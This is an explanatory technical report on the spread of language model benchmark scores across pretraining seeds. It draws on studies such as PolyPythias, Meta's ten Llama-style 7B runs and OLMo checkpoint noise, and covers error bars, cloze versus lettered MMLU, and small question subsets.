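# How much language model benchmark scores vary between pretraining runs that differ only in random seed

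## What a training seed changes and how the spread in scores is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The weights start at random values, and a program then feeds the network text in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to make that text more probable. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right.

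Researchers use these scores to choose between recipes. A recipe is everything about a training run except its random choices: the data, architecture, settings and length. Two runs of the same recipe with different random choices get different scores, and the gap ranges from a fraction of a point to several points. So when a score rises by one point after a change to the training data, researchers need to know how much it would have moved if only the random choices had changed.

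### What the seed controls

A computer makes its "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. In pretraining, the seed mainly sets the initialisation (the random starting values of the weights) and the data order. Changing the data order can also change what each training sequence contains. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining of small models from the open Pythia family with new seeds, and their code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each seed therefore produces sequences that no other seed does.

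The same seed gives the same model if nothing else in the computation varies. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a 163-million-parameter model twice with one seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and got weights that matched bit for bit. Runs with the same seed don't always match, because some low-level GPU libraries gain speed by running in a slightly unpredictable way. The seed doesn't control this behavior, so the only way to prevent it is to switch it off.

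A small early difference between two networks can grow during training because each update depends on the current weights, so networks that differ slightly get slightly different updates and move further apart. A linear model recovers because its training has a single best solution. Deeper networks have many solutions of about the same quality, so two runs can end at different ones. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else identical. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. At the end of training the networks were still different, but both had about 90% accuracy.

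Over 100 such runs, the one-bit change gave a standard deviation (SD) of 0.21 points in accuracy, against 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. A small language model behaved the same way. The spread therefore can't be divided neatly between initialisation and data order. Varying initialisation alone gave 0.23 points and shuffling alone 0.25. If the four sources in that experiment contributed independently, their combined SD would be about 0.47 points (author's calculation), far more than the measured 0.26.

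Studies disagree somewhat about when in training this sensitivity ends. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen, however, found nearly the full spread in accuracy even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes. The results probably differ because disturbing a network once has a much weaker effect than changing the data order for the rest of training.

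### Other things called seeds

Papers also report "seed variance" for two procedures that leave pretraining untouched.

Evaluation can have its own random seed, separate from the training seed. When a model writes out its answer, the program usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same weights can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine finished models with 20 evaluation seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks, including one with only 30 questions and another with 40. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise but can't show what a second pretraining run would have scored. When the score is computed directly from the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, nothing is sampled,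 so the evaluation seed has no effect.

The other is fine-tuning, a short further training of a pretrained model on one task. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a Google model for language understanding, 2,100 times on four tasks, always from the same pretrained weights. Their seeds changed the order of the task data and the starting values of one new layer, about 0.0006% of the model, and the two changes affected scores about equally. The overall SD was 6.9 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.28 points on a larger sentiment dataset. Part of the spread on the smaller datasets came from failed runs that scored about the same as always guessing the most common label. These results helped make researchers wary of single runs, but they come from small datasets and a mostly trained network,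 so they don't show how much scores vary between pretraining seeds.

### Two error bars for two questions

Suppose K runs of one recipe, each with its own training seed, get scores A₁ to A_K on the same benchmark, with mean Ā. The seed SD is

seed SD = √[ Σ (A_k − Ā)² / (K − 1) ]

The sampling error needs only one model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the N questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the score would move with another draw. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ the average, then

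sampling error = √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (N − 1) / N ]

When every answer is simply right or wrong, this becomes √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / N ]. A model that gets half of 164 questions right has a sampling error of about 4 points; at 65.5% on 5,000 questions it is 0.7. (Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of separate ones. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correct error was three times the simple one.)

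The seed SD measures how much the score on a fixed set of questions varies when the same recipe is rerun. The sampling error measures how much one model's score would vary across different sets of questions of the same kind. Either can be large while the other is small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model always gave the same answers, the sampling error would be about 5 questions, so the lead of 2 means little. Wang criticizes measuring noise by varying the training seed because every run is tested on the same questions, which leaves out the variation due to which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

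A claim that one recipe is better than another at some skill needs to account for variation across both seeds and test questions. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes this point by distinguishing an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that made it. Its method, the Multi-Bootstrap, redraws the seeds and test questions at random, with replacement, recomputes the average score, and repeats this many times to measure how much the average varies.

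### What if seeds flipped answers independently?

The two error bars are related, and a simple model shows how. Let pᵢ be the share of training seeds that get question i right. For any one seed the answer is then a coin toss with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the tosses on different questions are independent, their variances add, and since the score is the total divided by N,

variance of the score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

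Write p̄ for the average of the pᵢ, and V for their variance across questions, i.e. how unequal the questions are in difficulty. The same quantity is then

[ p̄(1 − p̄) − V ] / N

V can't be negative, so this can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄)/N, which is the square of the sampling error for right-or-wrong answers. With 1,000 questions and an average score of 50%, the sampling error is 1.6 points. If every pᵢ is 0.5, the seed SD is also 1.6 points. It is 1.3 points if the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and zero if all seeds get the same half of the questions right (author's calculations).

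So if the true seed SD is above the sampling error, a seed that does well on one question tends to do well on others. This adds a term to the variance, roughly the average covariance between pairs of questions, that doesn't shrink as questions are added. On 10,000 questions, independent flips give an SD of at most 0.5 points. An average covariance of 0.0001 raises that to 1.1, and no number of extra questions would bring it below 1 (author's calculation). But a seed SD below the sampling error doesn't show that answers are independent, because a large V would also keep it low.

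Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, published the formula and tested it on image classifiers, with 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths. For short training, the formula predicted an SD of 0.22 points, but the measured SD was 0.56. For the longest training, it fitted closely, at about 0.15. High scores among the longest-trained runs were mostly due to luck in which images the test set contained. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, and Jordan estimated that the SD would be 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

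I would be a mistake to carry that reassuring result straight over to language models.

Jordan found that the real variation was much larger when fine-tuning was unstable or when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. In the second case, the variance was at least six times higher. Benchmark questions are not a random sample of pretraining text, so language models are arguably an exception too.

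Wang also notes that answers to different questions can safely be treated as independent when only the evaluation seed varies, because each answer gets its own random draws. A training seed produces one set of weights that is used for every question, so the answers may be correlated. Comparing pairs of training seeds, Wang found more statistically significant differences than expected by chance on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but fewer than expected on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. Whether answers are correlated seems to depend on the benchmark.

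We can also use the ceiling to check published numbers. With 30 questions, evaluation seeds can't produce a true SD above 9.1 points (author's calculation), so the 15 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues report is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds.

### How few runs pin down an SD

A seed SD is itself an estimate, and usually a rough one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard chi-squared formula gives a 95% interval for the true SD as a multiple of the measured one (author's calculations):

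| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With three runs, a measured SD of 1 point is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3. Thomas used three runs each to try to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of randomness later in training. With the formula above, the SDs of the test loss (a measure of prediction error) are 0.0085 for the starting weights and 0.0061 for the later randomness. The post prints larger values because it leaves out the division by the number of runs. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data can't support the post's conclusion that the starting weights matter more. The assumption that scores are normally distributed can also fail, since a single collapsed run can dominate the SD.

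Cost keeps the number of runs low. The best-known early attempt to work around this is in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019), the paper on T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Raffel and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat every experiment, so they repeated only the baseline, training it ten times from scratch with new initialisations and data shuffling, and assumed that every variant had the same spread. Their tables bold any score within two SDs of the best. The SD was 0.24 points on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and 0.34 on the reading test SQuAD, but 3.2 on CB, which has 56 validation examples. All these scores were measured after fine-tuning, so the spread includes any noise from that stage.

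Sellam and colleagues released 25 complete pretraining runs of BERT that differed in initialisation and data order. Each took about 1,700 chip-hours. Around the same time, Siddharth Karamcheti, Laurel Orr and colleagues at Stanford CRFM (2021) released ten runs of GPT-2, five at 124 million parameters and five at 355 million, each with 610 saved checkpoints. GPT-2 is an earlier OpenAI design that predicts the next token, as current models do. With only five runs per size, the true SD could be almost three times the measured one. Later suites, including Meta's at 7 billion parameters, used ten runs.

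## Meta's ten 7B runs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models from scratch with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The runs used the same recipe and the same text in the same order, so only the initialisation differed. (One sentence late in the paper also mentions a data ordering seed, apparently by mistake, since the setup description and the results both say the order was fixed.) Each run covered 210 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 billion, for 21 in total. A run took 50,000 steps at 4.3 seconds each on 256 GPUs, which comes to about two and a half days per run and roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for all ten (author's calculation).

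The team tested all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in COPA the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. In HumanEval the model writes short programs, and in TriviaQA it answers trivia questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions.

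Madaan and colleagues' "seed variance" is an SD. They took the SD of the ten models' scores at each of the 21 stages and averaged the 21 values. Their 95% interval expresses sampling error, averaged over all 210 checkpoints, and extends the given distance on either side of the score. The mean scores come from the final checkpoints only. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report.

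| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Seed SD | 95% interval (±) | One standard error | Seed SD ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
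| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.43 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.10 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.52 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.6 |

Researchers usually compare finished models, for which the averaged SDs can be misleading. Across the ten final checkpoints, the SD was 0.12 on HellaSwag, about half the averaged figure, and 1.75 on HumanEval, well above the averaged 1.11. HumanEval scores start near zero, where they can't vary much between seeds, so the early checkpoints probably lower the average. On ARC-Challenge (0.87), COPA (2.04) and MMLU (0.49), the final values are close to the averages. Madaan and colleagues observed that the spread stays fairly constant as scores rise, and suggest that their estimates may therefore hold for longer training. The HellaSwag and HumanEval results don't fit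 this observation well, but SDs estimated from ten runs are imprecise. The 95% interval for the final SD is 0.08 to 0.21 on HellaSwag and 1.2 to 3.2 on HumanEval (author's calculation).

### Seed SD against standard error

Madaan and colleagues write that the seed variance is generally well below the 95% interval. They conclude that researchers who know the seed SD can make finer distinctions, for example between two data mixes, than the interval would allow. Every seed SD in the table is smaller than the interval beside it. But the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while the seed SD is a single standard deviation, so the comparison understates the seed variation by a factor of almost two. On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, the seed SD is about 1.6 times the standard error, which is the interval divided by 1.96.

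The ratio is between 0.4 and 0.6 on multiple-choice tests where the models score clearly above chance, including PIQA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning that the table leaves out. On tests where the models have to write out an answer, it is usually around 1 or higher, though HumanEval is the exception. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. Wang's results for Natural Questions and HellaSwag also fit it.

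On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, the seed SD is larger than the standard error, which independent flips can't explain, so runs that do better on some questions seem to do better on others too. Jordan proved that subtracting the independent-flip variance from the observed variance, then rescaling very slightly, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance between runs on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The independent-flip variance depends on the share of seeds that got each question right, which Madaan and colleagues don't report, but it can't exceed the squared standard error. Subtracting the squared standard error instead therefore gives a minimum for the estimate. By this method, the SD on an unlimited test would be at least 0.4 points for MMLU, 0.7 for BIG-Bench Hard and 0.2 for MATH (author's calculations). The MATH figure is large relative to the average score of 1.5%.

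These estimates are uncertain. With ten runs, the true SD could be as low as 0.7 times the measured one, which would lower a ratio of 1.6 to 1.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because averaging over 21 checkpoints adds some information. But the three benchmarks also have the highest ratios of the set, and picking out the highest values exaggerates them. MMLU's final checkpoints alone give a ratio of 1.3, with a 95% interval that includes 1. Some of MMLU's excess may also come from how its subjects are combined. They differ a lot in size, and if the published score weights them equally, questions in small subjects count for more and the simple standard error is too small. The same could be true of BIG-Bench Hard, which is also a collection of subtasks.

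### MMLU in two formats

After 210 billion tokens, the ten models averaged 25.86% on MMLU in its usual format, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In that format, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model's choice is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the choice is the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. The same models averaged 37.47% in cloze format. The seed SD was also lower than in the usual format, at 0.22 compared with 0.57, or 0.12 compared with 0.49 at the final checkpoint.

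In cloze format, the ratio of seed SD to standard error is 0.5, in line with the other multiple-choice tests. The questions and models are identical, so the extra spread with lettered answers must come from the format. A plausible cause is that a model that can't yet connect letters to answers picks some letters more often than others. If that tendency varies with the seed, and the correct answers aren't spread evenly over the letters, a small shift changes thousands of answers at once, which would make the changes correlated instead of independent.

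Madaan and colleagues also measured monotonicity, or how steadily a score rises during training. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. It is 1 for a score that never falls. The correlation was only 0.09 for standard MMLU, so the later checkpoint scored higher in about 55% of pairs. It was 0.95 for the cloze format and 0.99 for HellaSwag.

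The cloze format is less suitable for stronger models. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in cloze. To find where the standard score overtakes the cloze score, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then stayed above its cloze score. Across 70 models, the two formats correlated at 0.92. The team recommends cloze for comparing recipes early in training because it is less noisy and still predicts the later standard score. The argument is good, but the correlation comes from models of very different quality, which are easier to rank than two similar data mixes.

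### Do continuous metrics help?

A discrete metric measures only whether the answer was right, while a continuous one uses the model's probabilities, so it also reflects changes too small to alter the chosen answer. For each benchmark, Madaan and colleagues divided the mean score of the ten final checkpoints by the SD of those scores and called the result the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio was higher for the continuous metric on all ten benchmarks and formats where they compared the two. On HumanEval, it was 6.8 for the discrete metric and 124 for the continuous one.

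Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, object that this ratio uses the score of a single model as the signal. A benchmark is useful for choosing between recipes if different recipes get different scores on it, and one recipe's mean contains no information about that. (Their own ratio uses the spread between models instead.)

MMLU shows how serious the problem is. In the standard format, where the models are practically guessing, it has a ratio of 52, higher than ARC-Challenge at 46 or COPA at 39. Most of that 52 is just the 25% that any guesser gets. A rough correction is to subtract the chance level from the mean before dividing (author's calculations):

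| Benchmark | Discrete, as published | Continuous, as published | Discrete, above chance | Continuous, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| MMLU, standard | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

After the correction, the continuous metric is still clearly better on COPA and somewhat better on ARC-Challenge, but it is worse on HellaSwag and cloze MMLU. The ratio for standard MMLU drops to almost zero on either metric, as it should. The correction assumes that the continuous metric is the probability of the correct answer, as a figure caption in the paper says, but the appendix says it is the probability of the predicted answer. The corrected ratio also comes from only one recipe, so it doesn't answer Heineman and colleagues' objection. These ten runs can't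 establish that continuous metrics are better for comparing recipes, though they may well be.

Monotonicity is usually higher with the continuous metric. It rises from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA and from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, but falls from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.37 to 0.29 on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. On HellaSwag it is 0.99 with both metrics. The table's caption incorrectly states that monotonicity is higher with the continuous metric for all benchmarks. The wording in the body of the paper, "in almost all cases", is more accurate.

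### Fewer questions, more noise

Evaluating every checkpoint on every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for small subsets of questions that give nearly the same score. tinyBenchmarks picks 100 questions per benchmark using item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing. These models estimate the properties of each question together with the ability of each test taker. The method groups similar questions, keeps one representative from each group, and weights it by the group's size. A second version also uses the fitted item response model to predict the answers to the questions left out.

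Madaan and colleagues applied both versions to their ten runs. The seed SD on HellaSwag rose from 0.21 to 2.06 with the first version and 2.42 with the second. On ARC-Challenge it rose from 0.80 to 1.80 and 1.86, and on GSM8k from 0.41 to 1.16 and 1.49. The HellaSwag increase is about what having fewer questions would cause on its own. If flips are independent, the SD grows with the square root of the factor by which the number of questions is cut, so going from 10,042 questions to 100 multiplies it by about ten, from 0.21 to 2.1 (author's calculation). For ARC-Challenge the same calculation gives 2.7, which is higher than either measured value. Either the selection of questions helped there, or part of the original spread was common to many questions and so didn't grow.

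Small subsets can also change which model scores higher. When the team ranked 70 models on the full benchmarks and on the subsets, up to 12% of pairs swapped places on ARC-Challenge. Among the 14 strongest models, the second version reversed 31% of pairs on HellaSwag. The subsets estimate a single model's average score fairly well, so they are more useful for roughly gauging one model than for comparing two models with similar scores.

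Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, agree that these fixed subsets are noisy but blame the fixed selection. Madaan and colleagues had titled their section "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs", and the reply is headed "The False False Promise". In the model that Hofmann and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

p = logistic( a(θ − b) )

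where θ is the language model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A question carries most information, a²p(1 − p), when the model has an even chance of getting it right. Their program re-estimates θ after each answer and then asks the most informative question left, so a weak model gets easier questions than a strong one.

They measured noise as the total up-and-down movement of a score between checkpoints, relative to the score's overall change during training. With 100 questions, the noise was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for a random subset and 6.1 for the adaptive method. This is strong evidence that adaptive selection gives smoother training curves, but it doesn't show a lower seed SD, because all the checkpoints of each model came from a single training run.

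Madaan and colleagues also tried item analysis, a simpler tool from human testing. It scores each question by its discrimination, the correlation between getting that question right and doing well overall. They computed this on 56 weaker models, removed the lowest-scoring questions, up to 20% of the total, and tested the result on the 14 strongest models. The standard error fell and monotonicity improved, both slightly, but the average scores drifted. The main difficulty is that discrimination depends on which models are tested. A question that all the weaker models get wrong has zero discrimination among them but may still separate the strong ones.

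### How far the numbers carry

All ten runs used the same recipe and model size, and the resulting models are very weak by current standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.4% on MMLU, 88.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 96.2% on MATH for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. The ten models scored 25.9%, 29.1% and 1.5%. Their seed SDs on those three benchmarks are unlikely to apply to a model that solves most of the questions. They are more relevant to the small models that developers train to choose a recipe. Even so, Ettinger and colleagues found that small models scored at chance on some tasks, so they used substitute metrics, averaged scores over related tasks, and used more questions for noisy benchmarks.

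The fixed data order may have reduced the spread only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small test on models with 300 million parameters, with five runs for each condition. The SD of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. This fits the earlier finding that almost any small disturbance produces most of the spread. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the SD, and the loss can be stable even when benchmark scores vary.

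The checkpoints were still not public in March 2025, according to van der Wal and colleagues, so outsiders can't easily check or extend the analysis. Anyone with each model's answer to each question could easily replace the ceiling used above with the exact independent-flip value and test whether the excess on MMLU comes from a preference for certain letters.

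## Seed spread in the Pythia and OLMo models

Van der Wal and colleagues released all their models as the PolyPythias suite, which has ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At each size, nine runs are new and the tenth is the original Pythia model. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. A new seed changed both the initialisation and the data order, whereas Meta had kept the order fixed.

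The team concludes that training is largely stable. Accuracy rose along similar paths for nearly all seeds, and larger models did better. But on four of the eight benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, models of every size did about as well as guessing. The evidence for stability therefore comes from the other four: PIQA, the science question sets ARC-Easy and SciQ, and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

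"Largely stable" is hard to quantify because the team shows the spread only in charts and standardised scores, not as seed SDs in points. The raw results are in a public dataset called polypythias-evals, according to the *pythia-160m-seed1* model card from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. The card also lists six extra runs at 160M, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initialisation. Three runs of each kind could reveal only a very large difference between the two sources of spread.

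### Similar scores, different answers

Two runs can have the same score and still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models always pick the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If there are four options and the models pick each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means models trained with two different seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of questions (author's calculation).

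Scores can be stable despite this because gains and losses mostly cancel out. Let D be the share of questions that one seed gets right and the other gets wrong, which is at most 37.5% here. The independent-flip variance from earlier equals D/(2N) for a test with N questions, so with 1,000 questions the SD would be at most 1.4 points (author's calculation).

At step 1,000, the models had only just begun to give non-random answers, and the team suspects that all seeds started with the same wrong default answers. The early peak in agreement is therefore not evidence that the models had learned the same things. After step 10,000, each run kept moving towards its own final answers, but agreement between runs stayed flat.

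Pythia Paths, an anonymous 2026 note on the released files, reports that the seed 0 results at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, came from models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard version. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card partly supports this, since it says the 14M model it describes was trained only on deduplicated text. At these sizes, kappa therefore reflects a difference in data as well as in seed, and probably understates how well seeds agree.

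### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers in final accuracy on the four benchmarks where models beat chance. They flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs of the same model size. They report only two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

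The rule is weak with so few runs, because a bad run inflates the SD it is measured against. If two of ten runs are equally bad, neither can be more than two SDs below the mean, however low they score (author's calculation).

This happens in the published numbers. For each 410M seed, the team lists what it calls a regression coefficient, though the value behaves like a predicted average standardised score. It is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Seed 3 is clearly separate from those eight, but it is less than one SD below the mean because seed 4 makes the SD so large. By these numbers, the rule should have flagged only seed 4, so the team may not have applied it as described. The SD of the average score over all ten runs is at least about five times the SD over the eight normal ones (author's calculation), so a seed SD quoted for this model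 size is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the two outliers.

The predictions come from what the team calls training maps. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the mean and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. At 410M, the number of checkpoints a run spent in each state predicted its final score with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.99. At 160M, where no run failed, R² was 0.03. At the three smallest sizes it was 0.41 to 0.75, which is weak evidence because, with ten runs and effectively four predictors, R² would average 0.44 by chance (author's calculation). The maps seem useful for identifying failed runs but not for ranking healthy ones.

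They are also not much use as an early warning. The outliers left the normal sequence long before their scores fell, but reliably predicting the final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the compute.

### Checkpoint noise as a cheap stand-in

Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate noise without repeating the training run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, using a data mix from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family. Ten differed only in initialisation, and the other ten only in data order. Training all 20 took about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of the estimate for Meta's ten models.

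Their formula for seed noise first averages the last n checkpoints of each run. If U_i(t) is the score of run i at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint,

M_i = [ U_i(T − n + 1) + … + U_i(T) ] / n

seed noise = SD of M₁, …, M₁₀

They calculated data-order noise in the same way, averaged 20 checkpoints per run, and divided the SDs by the benchmark's mean score.

Because Heineman and colleagues average scores over checkpoints, the same set of runs would have lower seed noise by their definition than by that of Madaan and colleagues at Meta. Suppose the runs' underlying scores have an SD of B, and each checkpoint adds independent noise with an SD of C. Single final checkpoints then have an SD of √(B² + C²), while averages of 20 checkpoints have an SD of √(B² + C²/20). If B is 0.5 points and C is 0.7, these SDs are 0.86 and 0.52 points (author's calculation).

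Across benchmarks, initialisation noise (R² = 0.82) and data-order noise (R² = 0.86) both closely tracked checkpoint noise, the SD of scores over the last checkpoints of a single run. If a benchmark's score fluctuates more near the end of one run, it usually also varies more between seeds. Developers can therefore use checkpoint noise to rank benchmarks by noise, which requires only some extra evaluation because training runs save checkpoints anyway.

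But a high correlation doesn't show that the two noises are equal in size. If seed noise were three times checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1. Some of the correlation also comes from how the two noises are calculated. Even if B were zero everywhere, so that runs had no lasting differences, averages of 20 noisy checkpoints would still vary by C/√20, or 22% of checkpoint noise, and R² would still be high. Dividing both measures by the mean score raises the correlation further, because a benchmark with a very low mean gets a high value on both.

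Heineman and colleagues plot the seed noise for each benchmark and have released the evaluation data, but there is no published table of absolute SDs for the 20 runs. For a larger model, OLMo 2 13B, the published figures are enough to calculate checkpoint noise in points. The team gives the error of its score predictions both in points and relative to the true score, so dividing the first by the second gives the score. The table compares the results (author's calculations) with the seed SDs of Meta's 7B runs. For MMLU, it uses Meta's cloze figure because a score of 51% suggests that format.

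| Benchmark | OLMo 2 13B score | OLMo 2 13B checkpoint noise | Meta 7B seed SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 81 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| MMLU, cloze | 51 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GSM8k | 36 | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| HumanEval | 32 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

HumanEval is the noisiest benchmark in both columns, and HellaSwag is among the steadiest. But the ratio between the columns ranges from 0.4 on TriviaQA to more than 3 on GSM8k, which makes it risky to use one number in place of the other. Much of that range may be due to differences in the models' size, data and ability, so we can't derive a conversion factor from the table.

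Checkpoint noise can also be high on a benchmark with many questions. AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, has checkpoint noise of about 0.7 points for the 13B model. If answers changed independently, the noise would be at most 0.3 points (author's calculation), so many answers must change together from one checkpoint to the next. The same pattern appeared between seeds on MMLU in Meta's runs.

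A single unusual checkpoint can also distort the estimate. For OLMo 2 7B, the team repeatedly drew five of the last 30 checkpoints at random and recalculated the noise. On MMLU, 17% of draws gave more than double the estimate from all 30. Any given checkpoint would also appear in about 17% of draws, so one checkpoint probably causes most of this model's MMLU noise. The team's analysis suggests that 20 checkpoints are enough for most benchmarks, but it assumes that checkpoints are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring ones.

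Finally, checkpoint noise is variation within one run, so it can't show whether the whole run is unusually good or bad. A developer who had trained only seed 4 of the 410M Pythia model would have had no other seeds to show how far below normal its final score was.

### When scores fall into two clusters

A single SD describes scores well if most of them lie near the mean. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found tasks where they do not. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one, because only some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers.

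If a share q of runs score h and the rest score l, then

SD = (h − l) √[ q(1 − q) ]

If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the mean is 50% and the SD is 40 points, although no run scores near 50%. A small number of runs can also miss a cluster. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three runs all succeed and a 35% chance that ten do (author's calculations). The measured SD would then be small and very misleading.

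Clusters can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so the score jumps when one model falls in the low cluster and the next larger one falls in the high cluster. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped as model size increased, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

Some researchers attribute such jumps to right-or-wrong scoring, which hides gradual progress. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the clusters remained. So a continuous metric doesn't always remove such clusters, even if it reduces noise on ordinary benchmarks.

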